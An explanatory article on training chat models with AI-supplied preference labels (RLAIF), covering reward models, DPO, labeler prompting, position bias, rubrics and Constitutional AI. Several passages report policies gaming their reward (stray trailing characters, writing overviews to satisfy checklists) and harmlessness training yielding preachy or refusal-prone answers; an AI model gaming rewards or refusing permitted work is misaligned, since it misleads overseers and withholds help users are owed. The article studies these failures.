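# Replacing human preference labels with AI rankings: training chat models with RLAIF and checking the result

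## Preference labels and the AI models that supply them

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a way to train chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. An AI model picks the better of two answers, and the chat model learns to produce answers like the ones picked. RLAIF grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people make the comparisons. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in 2022, it said it had trained the model with RLHF.

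Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model at this stage. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produces George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Developers call this further training post-training, and much of it relies on comparisons between answers.

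### Why comparisons

The direct way to turn a predictor into an assistant is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce good answers to a set of prompts. Standard recipes still begin this way. But writing those answers is slow and expensive, and for many qualities there is no single right answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, lists safety, politeness, tone and creativity among these qualities.

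Comparing two answers is easier than writing a good one. Many people who could not write a good wedding toast can tell which of two toasts is better. Lambert says the same is true of AI models. If so, a model might usefully compare answers that it could not reliably write itself.

A comparison also carries information that an example answer lacks. SFT trains the model toward one particular answer, token by token, while a comparison applies to whole answers and includes one to steer away from. However, the label is only relative, so the preferred answer may still be wrong if the other was worse.

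### One prompt through the pipeline

Liu and colleagues take a real case from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The person comparing the answers preferred GPT-4's. This preference is the label. The prompt, the two answers and the label make a preference pair, and the person or model that supplies the label is the labeler.

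The two answers in PRISM came from different models, but in the standard pipeline both often come from the SFT model, which draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities and so gives different answers to the same prompt. If the SFT model had produced these two, the label would have to influence how it answers every other prompt, and would do so through a second model.

That second model is the reward model. Developers take a language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and train it on preference pairs until it can score any answer to any prompt. To get from "this one is better" to a number, they use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $r(A)$ for the score of answer A. Then

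$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Only the gap counts: add 100 to every score and no probability changes, so a reward of 4 means nothing until there is another reward to set beside it.

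Training makes the observed labels as probable as possible under this formula. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer one point above the Zuma answer, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the Ramaphosa answer one point below, the loss is 1.31, and training raises that answer's score relative to the other nearly three times as strongly. Pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly therefore affect its training the most.

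The loss reflects which answer won, but not why. GPT-4's answer was correct, but it was also longer and included a polite caution. A reward model could fit this label by learning to prefer correct answers or by learning to prefer long, cautious ones. Only other pairs, in which the short answer is correct, can distinguish between the two.

With the reward model in hand, reinforcement learning begins. The chat model in training, called the policy, starts as a copy of the SFT model. It generates answers to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set this pattern in 2022, used on the order of 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, by Lambert's account. The objective is

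$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and the first term is its average reward. The second term penalizes drift from the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

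Training penalizes the policy for drifting because the reward model is only a stand-in for the labeler and is least reliable on answers unlike those in its training pairs. With too much optimization, the policy can produce poor text that still scores well, a failure known as over-optimization. The flaws can be minor. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) noticed in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that their trained summarizers often ended a summary with stray periods or spaces, possibly because the reward model scored those summaries higher. They removed these characters before showing the summaries to human raters.

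The objective has an exact solution. The ideal policy takes each answer's probability under the SFT model, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescales so that the total is 1. Suppose the SFT model gives the Zuma and Ramaphosa answers equally often, and the Ramaphosa answer's reward is higher by 1. The ideal policy then gives the Ramaphosa answer about 7 times as often when $\beta = 0.5$, and about 22,000 times as often when $\beta = 0.1$.

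Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, runs that solution backwards. If the reward determines the ideal policy, then the policy determines the reward: $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. Put what remains into the reward model's loss and the result is a loss for the policy itself:

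$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The DPO loss falls when the policy raises the chosen answer's probability, relative to the SFT model, by more than it raises the rejected one's. There is no separate reward model to train, and the policy doesn't have to generate anything during training. This simplicity made preference training affordable for small groups. The drawback is that the policy learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by other models. Lambert reports that DPO did slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons, and judges that the data usually matter more than the choice of algorithm.

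### The one step that changes

People contribute to this pipeline by writing example answers for SFT and by labeling pairs of answers. RLAIF changes only the labeling. A language model receives the prompt, the two answers and an instruction to pick the better one, and its pick replaces the person's. The reward model, its loss, the objective and the penalty stay the same, and DPO works the same way with AI labels.

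An AI labeler can return a fraction instead of a single verdict, for example 60% for the first answer and 40% for the second, and Lee and colleagues trained their reward models on such fractions. With an all-or-nothing label, training keeps widening the gap between the two answers' scores for as long as it continues. With a 60% label, it stops widening the gap at about 0.4, where the Bradley–Terry model gives the first answer a 60% chance of being preferred, so answers that were close in preference can keep similar scores.

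Even in RLHF, a reward model rather than a person scores the policy's answers during reinforcement learning, so RLAIF is a less drastic change than its name suggests. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) made this point in *Constitutional AI*, the paper that introduced the term. They worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and used AI labels only for harmlessness, with a written list of principles to guide the labeler. People still labeled helpfulness.

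AI labels have since become common. Lambert calls RLAIF a default method and notes that most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods now use labels from a strong model. When Anthropic announced a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it listed "rankings of possible responses" among the training data that Claude itself produces. According to Lambert, the leading laboratories still regard human labels as a competitive advantage.

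### Teacher, labeler and judge

A strong model can do more in this pipeline than label preferences. In *Lecture 7* of a 2026 course on the same material, Lambert observes that developers reuse a single model for many roles. Three of those roles need separate names.

A *teacher* writes answers that another model learns to copy. For the South Africa prompt, it would write the sentence about Ramaphosa, and SFT would train the policy to reproduce it. A *labeler* picks one of two existing answers, for use in training. A *judge* does nearly the same thing after training. It compares or scores a finished model's answers, and its verdicts go into a benchmark result. They don't change the model being judged, but a developer may well use them to choose which model to release.

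AI's success at replacing humans in one role is weak evidence that it can replace them in another. According to Lambert, AI-written answers have largely replaced human ones for SFT. Academic studies find AI preference labels comparable to human ones, yet the big laboratories still pay for human labels. In evaluation, AI judges make scoring cheap, but people still have to build the benchmarks and establish the correct verdicts.

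Results are harder to interpret when one model fills two of these roles, such as teacher and labeler. The developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, built preference pairs by taking the chosen answer from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected answer from a much smaller one, Qwen 3 0.6B, so model size determined the label. Such pairs teach by contrast, but they also train the policy toward the large model's own writing. If the policy improves, the cause could be the comparison or the exposure to better answers. A milder version of this problem arises whenever a strong model labels a pool that includes its own answers or those of related models, since models tend to favor text like their own.

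Using the same model as labeler and judge is the riskier combination. Suppose a labeler rates long answers too highly. The reward model learns this bias from the labels, and the policy then learns to write long answers. If the same model also serves as judge, it will overrate those answers again. The two roles can overlap slightly even in careful work. To choose which version of each trained policy to keep, Lee and colleagues picked four candidates with high rewards, had an off-the-shelf language model compare their answers with the SFT model's, and read about a dozen examples themselves. An AI judge therefore influenced which version they kept, although people supplied the final win rates (the share of comparisons that a model wins).

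Two claims about AI feedback are often made together but need different tests. The first is that AI labels train as good a model as human labels do. This can be tested by training two policies that differ only in where the labels came from and having people compare their answers. Lee and colleagues did this for summaries and helpful dialogue and found that people preferred the two policies about equally. The second claim is that a high score from an AI judge shows that a model is more helpful to people. This can be tested without new training, by comparing the judge's ranking of a set of finished models with a ranking by people who used them or read their answers.

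AI labels might train excellent models even if AI judges rank finished models badly, perhaps because the differences between good models are subtler than those within a typical preference pair. The reverse is also possible. A developer who trains a policy on GPT-4's labels and then reports a higher score from GPT-4 as judge has tested neither the labels nor the judge, because the score would rise whether the policy had become more helpful or had only learned to match GPT-4's preferences.

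## How to get preference labels from a language model

The usual method for getting AI labels follows Lee and colleagues, who had PaLM 2, a 2023 family of Google models, compare pairs of summaries and pairs of chat answers. Most of the work is deciding how to ask the model the question and how to read its reply.

### From a prompt to a label

A developer first collects prompts like those that users will send. For summarization, Lee and colleagues used Reddit posts. Each prompt needs at least two answers. If the answers come from the SFT model, the reward model learns from the kind of text it will later score. Bai and colleagues suspected that this improves results, at least early in reinforcement learning. A pool of different models gives more variety, including answers better than any the policy can write yet.

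The instructions come next. The short version for summaries tells the labeler that it is an expert rater and asks it to "output 1 or 2 to indicate which summary is better". The detailed version first defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as a guide for human raters would. The prompt ends with the post, the two summaries and the words "Preferred Summary=", so that the model is likely to output 1 or 2 as the next token.

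The labeler can also write out its reasoning before it chooses, which takes two calls. The first prompt ends with a request to explain which summary is better. The developer then adds the explanation to the prompt, appends "Preferred Summary=" and calls the model again.

The model's probabilities for that next token hold more information than the verdict. Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.63 and "2" a probability of 0.27, with the other 0.10 spread over irrelevant tokens. Dividing both by their sum, 0.90, gives 0.70 for the first summary and 0.30 for the second.

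The order of the answers can affect the labeler's choice, which is called position bias. To correct for this, the model is called again with the answers swapped, and the two probabilities are averaged. In one of the Reddit posts, someone has adopted kittens with a parasite and wants the fee back. Summary A mentions the diagnosis and the agency's disclaimer about vet bills, while summary B is two short sentences. If the labeler gives A a probability of 0.70 when A comes first and 0.40 when A comes second, the label is the average, 0.55.

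That is a much weaker preference than the first call suggested. In both calls, the labeler chose whichever response came first, with a preference of 0.60 for B when B was first. The result favors A only because the labeler preferred A more strongly when A was first.

The last step is to keep the label at 0.55 instead of rounding it up to a win for A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 0.55 trains the reward model toward a score gap of 0.2 between the summaries, while the single reading of 0.70 would have trained it toward a gap of 0.85. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels gave much better results than all-or-nothing ones.

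### What each choice is worth

Lee and colleagues tested variants of the prompt on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labeled pairs per task. They measured labeler agreement by rounding each soft label to a single preferred response and counting how often it matched the human choice.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, with two worked examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
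| Short, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

On summaries, detailed instructions and reasoning together raised agreement only from 76.1% to 78.0%. With this many pairs, chance can move a figure by about 1.5 points either way, so the order of neighboring rows means little. Detailed instructions helped with summaries but hardly at all with dialogue, perhaps because a good summary has to meet more requirements.

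Worked examples in the prompt helped only with harmlessness. On summaries, including eight examples lowered agreement to 69.8%. To check whether poorly chosen examples were the cause, Lee and colleagues tried ten different ones, one at a time, and none beat the prompt without examples.

Having the labeler write several explanations, with some randomness, and averaging the resulting preferences also lowered agreement. With 16 explanations per pair, agreement on summaries fell from 78.0% to 76.2% at the lowest level of randomness and to 72.8% at the highest, probably because random sampling produces worse explanations. For the kitten post, one such explanation favored the short summary for including a diagnosis that only the long one mentions. Bai and colleagues had seen a small gain from averaging five explanations with a different model, so this result may not apply to every labeler.

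Human labelers of the same dataset agree with one another on an estimated 73–77% of pairs, so 78% agreement left little room to improve. But Lee and colleagues had kept only the summary pairs on which the human labeler was confident, and those are probably easier to judge.

Small gains in agreement may still matter. Lee and colleagues trained one policy on labels with 76.1% agreement and another on labels with 78.0% agreement. People preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. This is only weak evidence because it comes from a single pair of policies.

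More recent results are evidence against the advice on reasoning. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared prompts with and without written reasoning, taking the probability-weighted average of the model's possible verdicts. The prompts without reasoning were more accurate in 30 of 40 cases. A likely cause is that an explanation usually ends by naming a winner, which pushes the probability of that option close to 1, so the label is no longer soft. Bai and colleagues had already run into this problem. They got better results by clamping the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which keeps the direction of the preference but discards nearly all of its strength.

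According to Lambert, developers have nonetheless moved from reading the probabilities a model assigns to the two options to letting the model explain its reasoning before it chooses. A developer with a few hundred human labels can use them to test both methods.

### Labeler size and position bias

Model choice mattered far more than prompt wording. Lee and colleagues ran the same summary comparisons with three sizes of PaLM 2. To measure position bias, they swapped the order of the summaries in each pair and counted the pairs where the labeler picked the same position both times.

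| Labeler | Agreement with people | Same position picked both times |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (largest) | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 XS (smallest) | 62.7% | 56% |

The smallest model chose by position on more than half of the pairs. When the largest model chose by position, it picked the first answer 94% of the time, while the two smaller models picked the second 91% and 99% of the time. A correction designed for one labeler, such as always showing the weaker model's answer first, could therefore make things worse with another.

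We can roughly estimate how much position bias lowers the smallest model's agreement with human labels. Suppose its averaged label is no better than a coin flip on the 56% of pairs where it chose the same position in both orders. To reach 62.7% agreement overall, it must then match the human label on 79% of the remaining pairs. The same calculation gives 80% for the middle model and 84% for the largest. Most of the gap between the models would then come from pairs on which the smallest model had no stable preference, although the pairs on which it did have one were probably the easy ones.

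Showing the labeler each pair of responses in both orders and averaging the results removes the bias toward one position. If the labeler has no preference between the responses themselves, the averaged label is close to 0.5 and the reward model learns little from it. If labels had to be 0 or 1 and the order were not swapped, these pairs would be recorded as clear preferences, and the order of presentation would decide more than half of them.

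These models are three years old and current ones are far more capable, so the size of the bias has to be measured again for each labeler. The two calls already included in the procedure are enough to measure it.

### Ranking or scoring several answers at once

Comparing answers two at a time takes many calls when a prompt has many answers. Seven answers make 21 pairs, which take 42 calls if each pair is compared in both orders. A labeler can instead rank all seven in one call, which gives a label for every pair. *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, by Zhu, Frick and colleagues, introduced Nectar, a dataset of such rankings by GPT-4, along with a chat model trained on it.

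The 21 labels all come from one ranking, however, so a single mistake can affect several of them. If the labeler puts the worst answer first, six pairs are wrong. A ranking also records a near tie the same way as a clear win. Position bias is harder to remove than with pairs, because seven answers can appear in 5,040 orders. A developer can shuffle the answers for each prompt so that no model's answers always come first, but this doesn't remove the bias from any single ranking. The format suits large pools of answers that clearly differ in quality.

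A labeler can also score each answer on several qualities. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known dataset of this type. Cui and colleagues gathered 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets and drew four models at random to answer each prompt, from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to small open models. GPT-4 scored each of the 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, which produced slightly over a million scores. Cui and colleagues used these scores to form about 340,000 preference pairs.

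Several design choices were meant to make the scores more consistent. GPT-4 received a written description of what each score from 1 to 5 means, and it gave a reason with each score. It saw all four answers to a prompt together, so it could judge them by one standard. The pool included strong and weak models from the same family, whose answers sound alike but differ in quality. Without this mix, a reward model could have learned to reward a family's style.

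Separate scores seem somewhat more informative than a single overall grade. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of the separate scores and another on an overall grade that GPT-4 had given each answer on its own. Across four sets of human preferences, the first model predicted the human choice 71.0% of the time and the second 69.9%. The largest difference, 65.2% against 62.0%, was on a set that neither had trained on. However, only the separate scores came from seeing the four answers together, which may explain some of the difference.

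The main benefit of separate scores is that a developer can combine them later in different ways. Suppose one answer scores 5 for helpfulness and 2 for truthfulness, and another scores 3 and 4. Their plain averages tie at 3.5, but any extra weight on truthfulness puts the second answer ahead. With a single verdict, the developer could not see how the labeling model had weighted the two qualities. Separate scores suit projects whose priorities may change and datasets whose users will have different priorities.

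### Written principles

Bai and colleagues wanted to change what the labeler looks for without collecting new human labels. In their method, Constitutional AI, the criteria are a short list of written principles. The method has two stages, and only the second produces preference labels.

The first stage produces example answers for SFT. A model trained only to be helpful receives a prompt that people wrote to provoke harmful behavior, such as a request for help hacking a neighbor's wifi, and complies. The developer then has the same model criticize its answer against a principle and rewrite it to remove the problem. In the wifi case, the rewritten answer calls the hacking an invasion of privacy and advises against it. Bai and colleagues repeated the criticism and rewriting four times per prompt, drawing at random from 16 principles, and trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers and ordinary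 helpful ones. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewrites were generally less harmful than the originals, and the first rewrite removed most of the harm.

In the second stage, the resulting model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. The developer gives a labeler the conversation, one of 16 principles and the two answers as options (A) and (B), then reads the probabilities of the two letters. One principle is to pick the answer "that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Drawing a different principle for each label made the reward model more robust than using the same one throughout. The developer trained the reward model on 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness and 135,296 human labels for helpfulness.

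People then compared the finished models in open-ended conversations. They judged the models trained on AI labels significantly more harmless than those trained on human harmlessness labels, and less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. The human labels were at a disadvantage because Bai and colleagues had collected them under older instructions, which tended to reward evasive answers such as a flat refusal. For the final comparison, they told raters to prefer an answer that explained its objection. The experiment shows that AI labels can reflect a new instruction well, but it is weaker evidence that they beat human labels collected under the same instruction.

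Training for too long on these labels made the policy harsh with users, or led it to end its answers with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to steer the labeler away from preachy or accusatory answers, which seemed to help. With human labelers, the same correction would have required new instructions and a new round of labeling.

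Anthropic still trains Claude with a constitution, but it has changed the document and how it uses it. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) explains the reasons for the behavior it calls for, whereas the 2022 experiment used short standalone instructions. Anthropic says it uses the document at various stages of training. Claude uses it to rank possible answers and to write material that helps a model learn the constitution, conversations to which it might apply, and answers in line with its values. The rankings correspond to the second stage of the 2022 method, and the written answers serve much the same purpose as the first stage. Anthropic says these uses influenced how it wrote the document.

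Written principles suit qualities that a developer can describe but ordinary raters would interpret in different ways, such as how a response declines a request.

### A score in place of a comparison

All the formats so far produce labels before reinforcement learning begins. As training changes the policy, its answers become less like the ones the reward model learned from, which Lee and colleagues call staleness. One fix is to periodically label new answers and retrain the reward model, but this is slow.

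Their alternative, direct RLAIF (d-RLAIF), has no reward model. Whenever the policy writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the labeler rates it from 1 to 10, and the rating becomes the reward. As with pairs, the method uses the probabilities and not just the most likely number:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

If the labeler gives a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, then $s$ is 7.1. Lee and colleagues rescale the result to run from −1 to 1, which turns 7.1 into about 0.36. With the average, the reward can differ between answers that would all get a 7 if the labeler named a single number. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that the average was more accurate than the single most probable verdict in 92 of 120 cases.

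The labeler sees only one answer at a time, so there is no order to swap. However, it must apply the same standard across many thousands of separate calls. It must also run throughout training, which makes a very large labeler expensive. Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 as the labeler, and people preferred the resulting summaries to those from a policy trained through a reward model with a labeler of the same size. The method suits a developer who has a fast labeler and expects the policy to move far from its starting point.

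### Rubrics written for each prompt

A rubric lists criteria for answering one particular prompt, and the labeler checks the answer against each. With a single score from 1 to 10, the labeler has to decide which criteria matter. According to Lambert, rubrics came into wide use in late 2024 and 2025, as developers tried to extend a successful kind of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the final answer to a mathematics or programming problem and gives the reward. Most requests to a chat model can't be checked this way, but many have parts that are nearly as checkable.

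Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the checks into a reward with a weighted average:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Lambert gives an example rubric for a prompt in which a museum curator wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. The rubric separates hard rules from softer principles. The table shows the scores of two imagined answers on a shortened version of this rubric, with a weight of 1.0 for each rule and 0.3 for each principle.

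| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly five distinct artifacts | 1.0 | met | met |
| Each from a different culture and period | 1.0 | not met | met |
| Describes why each one matters | 1.0 | met | met |
| Clear and well organized | 0.3 | met | not met |
| Engaging language | 0.3 | met | not met |
| Reward | | 2.6 / 3.6 = 0.72 | 3.0 / 3.6 = 0.83 |

Answer B is dull and untidy but does what the curator asked, so it wins. With equal weights, A would win by 0.80 to 0.60. The rubric also records why A lost, which a preference label or a 1–10 score doesn't.

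A strong model usually writes the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models draft them from reference answers for about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts, then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In a further experiment, they trained on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which physicians wrote the grading criteria, and tested on 1,000 others. The trained model reached 23.9% when rewarded with a plain 1–10 score, 32.0% with rubrics that a model wrote without seeing reference answers, 35.9% with rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers, and 34.8% with rubrics written by people.

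HealthBench grades by rubric, which favors a policy trained on rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini served as both labeler and judge. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is a more informative test because it needs no judge. On it, the rubric-trained policy beat the one trained on plain scores by 7% in relative terms, compared with 31% on HealthBench after training on the larger medical set.

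The weights mattered less than the museum example suggests. Removing them from the HealthBench rubrics raised the result from 37.2% to 38.8%. In the main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues got the best result by showing the labeler the whole rubric and having it give one overall score, instead of using the formula.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares formats more cleanly, because it used the same labeler for each. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 real user prompts, using answers of varying quality to identify possible failures. It then scored pairs of answers from 0 to 100 on each item, with small programs to verify items such as a required keyword. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, and used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. They repeated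 the process with UltraFeedback's four qualities in place of the checklist, and again with one overall score per answer.

| Labels used for training | InFoBench (detailed instructions) | IFEval (format rules) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 77.3 |
| One overall score | 76.1 | 75.2 |
| Four fixed qualities | 80.0 | 74.6 |
| Checklist per prompt | 84.1 | 78.6 |

On both benchmarks, training on one overall score from the 72-billion-parameter labeler made the small model worse, while training on checklists from the same labeler improved it. For example, on a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the labeler gave 100 points both to a correct translation and to a string of fragments in several languages. With a checklist, it scored them 95.2 and 0. The advantage of checklists was largest on prompts with explicit requirements. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general chat,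 the four fixed qualities did slightly better than checklists after a correction for length.

A policy can exploit a rubric too. In early runs, the model sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, which satisfied many checklist items. The researchers added a criterion to every checklist requiring the answer to address the request directly and without irrelevant material. Rubrics can also supplement a program's check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, points out that a right-or-wrong reward doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning, and describes rubrics that penalize spurious steps toward a correct result.

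### Checks before training

The most useful check is to have people label a few hundred of the same pairs. Cui and colleagues had three students each compare 400 pairs, drawn from UltraFeedback and from their test prompts. Ties were allowed, so chance agreement was 33%. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another (55–58%), and it matched the majority view of the three on 68.6% of pairs. A labeler's agreement rate therefore means little without the human agreement rate on the same pairs. With 400 pairs, the agreement rate is accurate to within about 5 points, which is enough to detect a bad labeler but not to choose between two good prompts.

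The human sample can also test the soft labels. Among pairs labeled near 0.7, people should pick the favored answer about 70% of the time. If they pick it 55% of the time, the labels are overconfident and need to move toward 0.5. The same sample shows whether the labeler picks the longer answer more often than people do. The swapped calls give the rate of position bias without human help. Computing it separately for each type of prompt can reveal a type on which the labeler is choosing by position, even when the average is acceptable.

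Someone should also read the answers with the highest and lowest scores. Argilla, a company that makes data-labeling tools, sorted the UltraFeedback dataset by the overall score of the chosen answers and browsed the top. Some of those answers were plainly bad, and GPT-4's own written critiques of them were negative. Developers had already trained a popular model, Zephyr, on pairs built from these scores. Argilla rebuilt the pairs. Automatically comparing each score with its critique would have caught the error earlier.

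The last check is which quality the labels favor when two good ones conflict. *Helpful or Safe?* took 500 random pairs from the version of UltraFeedback that merges the four scores into one label, and rescored them with other reward models. Two general-purpose models agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. A scorer trained on safety data agreed on 45.2%, slightly less than chance. The merged label's lean toward helpfulness is unsurprising, since UltraFeedback's four qualities don't include safety. A developer who wants to favor caution in some of those conflicts can run a safety scorer over the batch, pull out the pairs where it disagrees with the labels, and decide which answer should win before training the policy on them.

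## Whether AI labels train as good a model as human labels

The most direct test is still Lee and colleagues' experiment with PaLM 2. For each of three tasks, they trained two policies from the same preference pairs, one using labels from people and the other using labels from PaLM 2 L, the largest model in the family. A separate group of people then compared the two policies' answers.

The summarization pairs came from 92,000 comparisons that OpenAI had collected on summaries of Reddit posts. The two dialogue tasks, helpfulness and harmlessness, used Anthropic datasets with more than 40,000 training pairs each. All policies and reward models started from PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model.

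For summaries and helpfulness, raters saw a prompt with answers from several policies, including the SFT model, and ranked them without ties. For harmlessness, they marked each answer as harmless or harmful, because many answers were equally safe and therefore hard to rank. Three people did each of the about 2,000 rating tasks, and the raters agreed with one another reasonably well.

The policies differed mainly, but not only, in the source of their labels. The AI labels were soft, giving each response a probability of being the better one, while the human labels simply marked one response as preferred. For summaries, Lee and colleagues also started the two reward models from different versions of PaLM 2 XS, choosing for each the version that made it more accurate.

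### The results

| Comparison | Win rate | Win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI labels against SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human labels against SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness: AI labels against SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: human labels against SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: AI labels against human labels | 52% | 50% |

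Both kinds of label clearly improved on SFT, and raters had no significant preference between the two resulting policies.

The last column matters because preference training made the summaries longer. They averaged 164 characters with AI labels and 161 with human labels, against 132 for the SFT model. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then used its prediction for summaries of equal length. For summaries, this removed more than half of each policy's lead over SFT. With AI labels, the win rate fell from 21 points above 50% to 9 points above. The correction may go too far, since a longer summary can cover more of the post, which is part of what makes a summary good. But it lowers both policies' win rates by about the same amount, so it hardly affects the comparison between them.

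The experiment supports the claim that AI labels train about as good a model as human labels, but not that the two are equal. Two of these comparisons appear again in the side experiments, which gives a rough idea of the noise. On summaries, the model trained on AI labels beat the SFT model 71% of the time in one round and 67% in another, or 59% and 63% at equal length. The model trained on human labels beat it 73% and 74% of the time, or 61% and 67% at equal length. With swings of this size, the experiment could easily miss a real disadvantage of three or four points for either kind of label.

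The policy trained on AI labels scored higher on harmlessness. Raters marked 88% of its answers as harmless, against 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for the SFT model. Correcting for length widened the lead slightly, to 91% against 78%. This is the largest difference in the experiment, but the harmless rate is the weakest measure of overall quality, because a model that refused every request would score 100%. The higher rate could mean that the policy handles dangerous questions better, or only that it has become less willing to answer.

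Lee and colleagues also read the summaries. In one Reddit post, someone has bought a used computer for 5,000 kr and a monitor for about 2,000 kr, and their mother wants the computer returned. The SFT summary leaves out the prices. The summary from the policy trained on human labels gives both correctly. The summary from the policy trained on AI labels adds that some of the money came from a shared family card and that the mother worries about being ripped off, but it wrongly gives the computer's price as 7,000 kr.

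Elsewhere, the policy trained on human labels made things up, such as giving an author's age as 20 when the author never stated it. The policy trained on AI labels wrote more run-on sentences. These differences may be due to chance, since a blind rating of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

### Smaller labelers and combined labels

PaLM 2 L is much larger than the policies it helped to train, so its labels might have worked only because they passed a stronger model's knowledge to a weaker one. To test this, Lee and colleagues repeated the summarization experiment with PaLM 2 XS as the labeler. It matched the human label on only 62.7% of pairs, compared with 78.0% for the large model. Yet people preferred the resulting policy to SFT 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% for the large labeler. At equal summary length, both figures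 were 59%.

The same small labeler produced a better policy with d-RLAIF, which has no reward model. The d-RLAIF policy beat SFT 74% of the time, or 65% at equal length. It beat the policy trained through a reward model 60% of the time, or 56% at equal length. Lee and colleagues suggest that d-RLAIF did better because nothing is lost in training a reward model and because the labeler doesn't go stale as the policy changes.

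A further experiment, on helpful dialogue, used exactly the same model as labeler and starting policy. The trained model had a 66% win rate over its earlier version, so the labeler doesn't need to be stronger than the policy, at least for early gains.

Combining human and AI labels didn't help. A policy trained on both beat SFT 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained on human labels alone, and won 48% of direct comparisons with that policy. Neither difference was significant.

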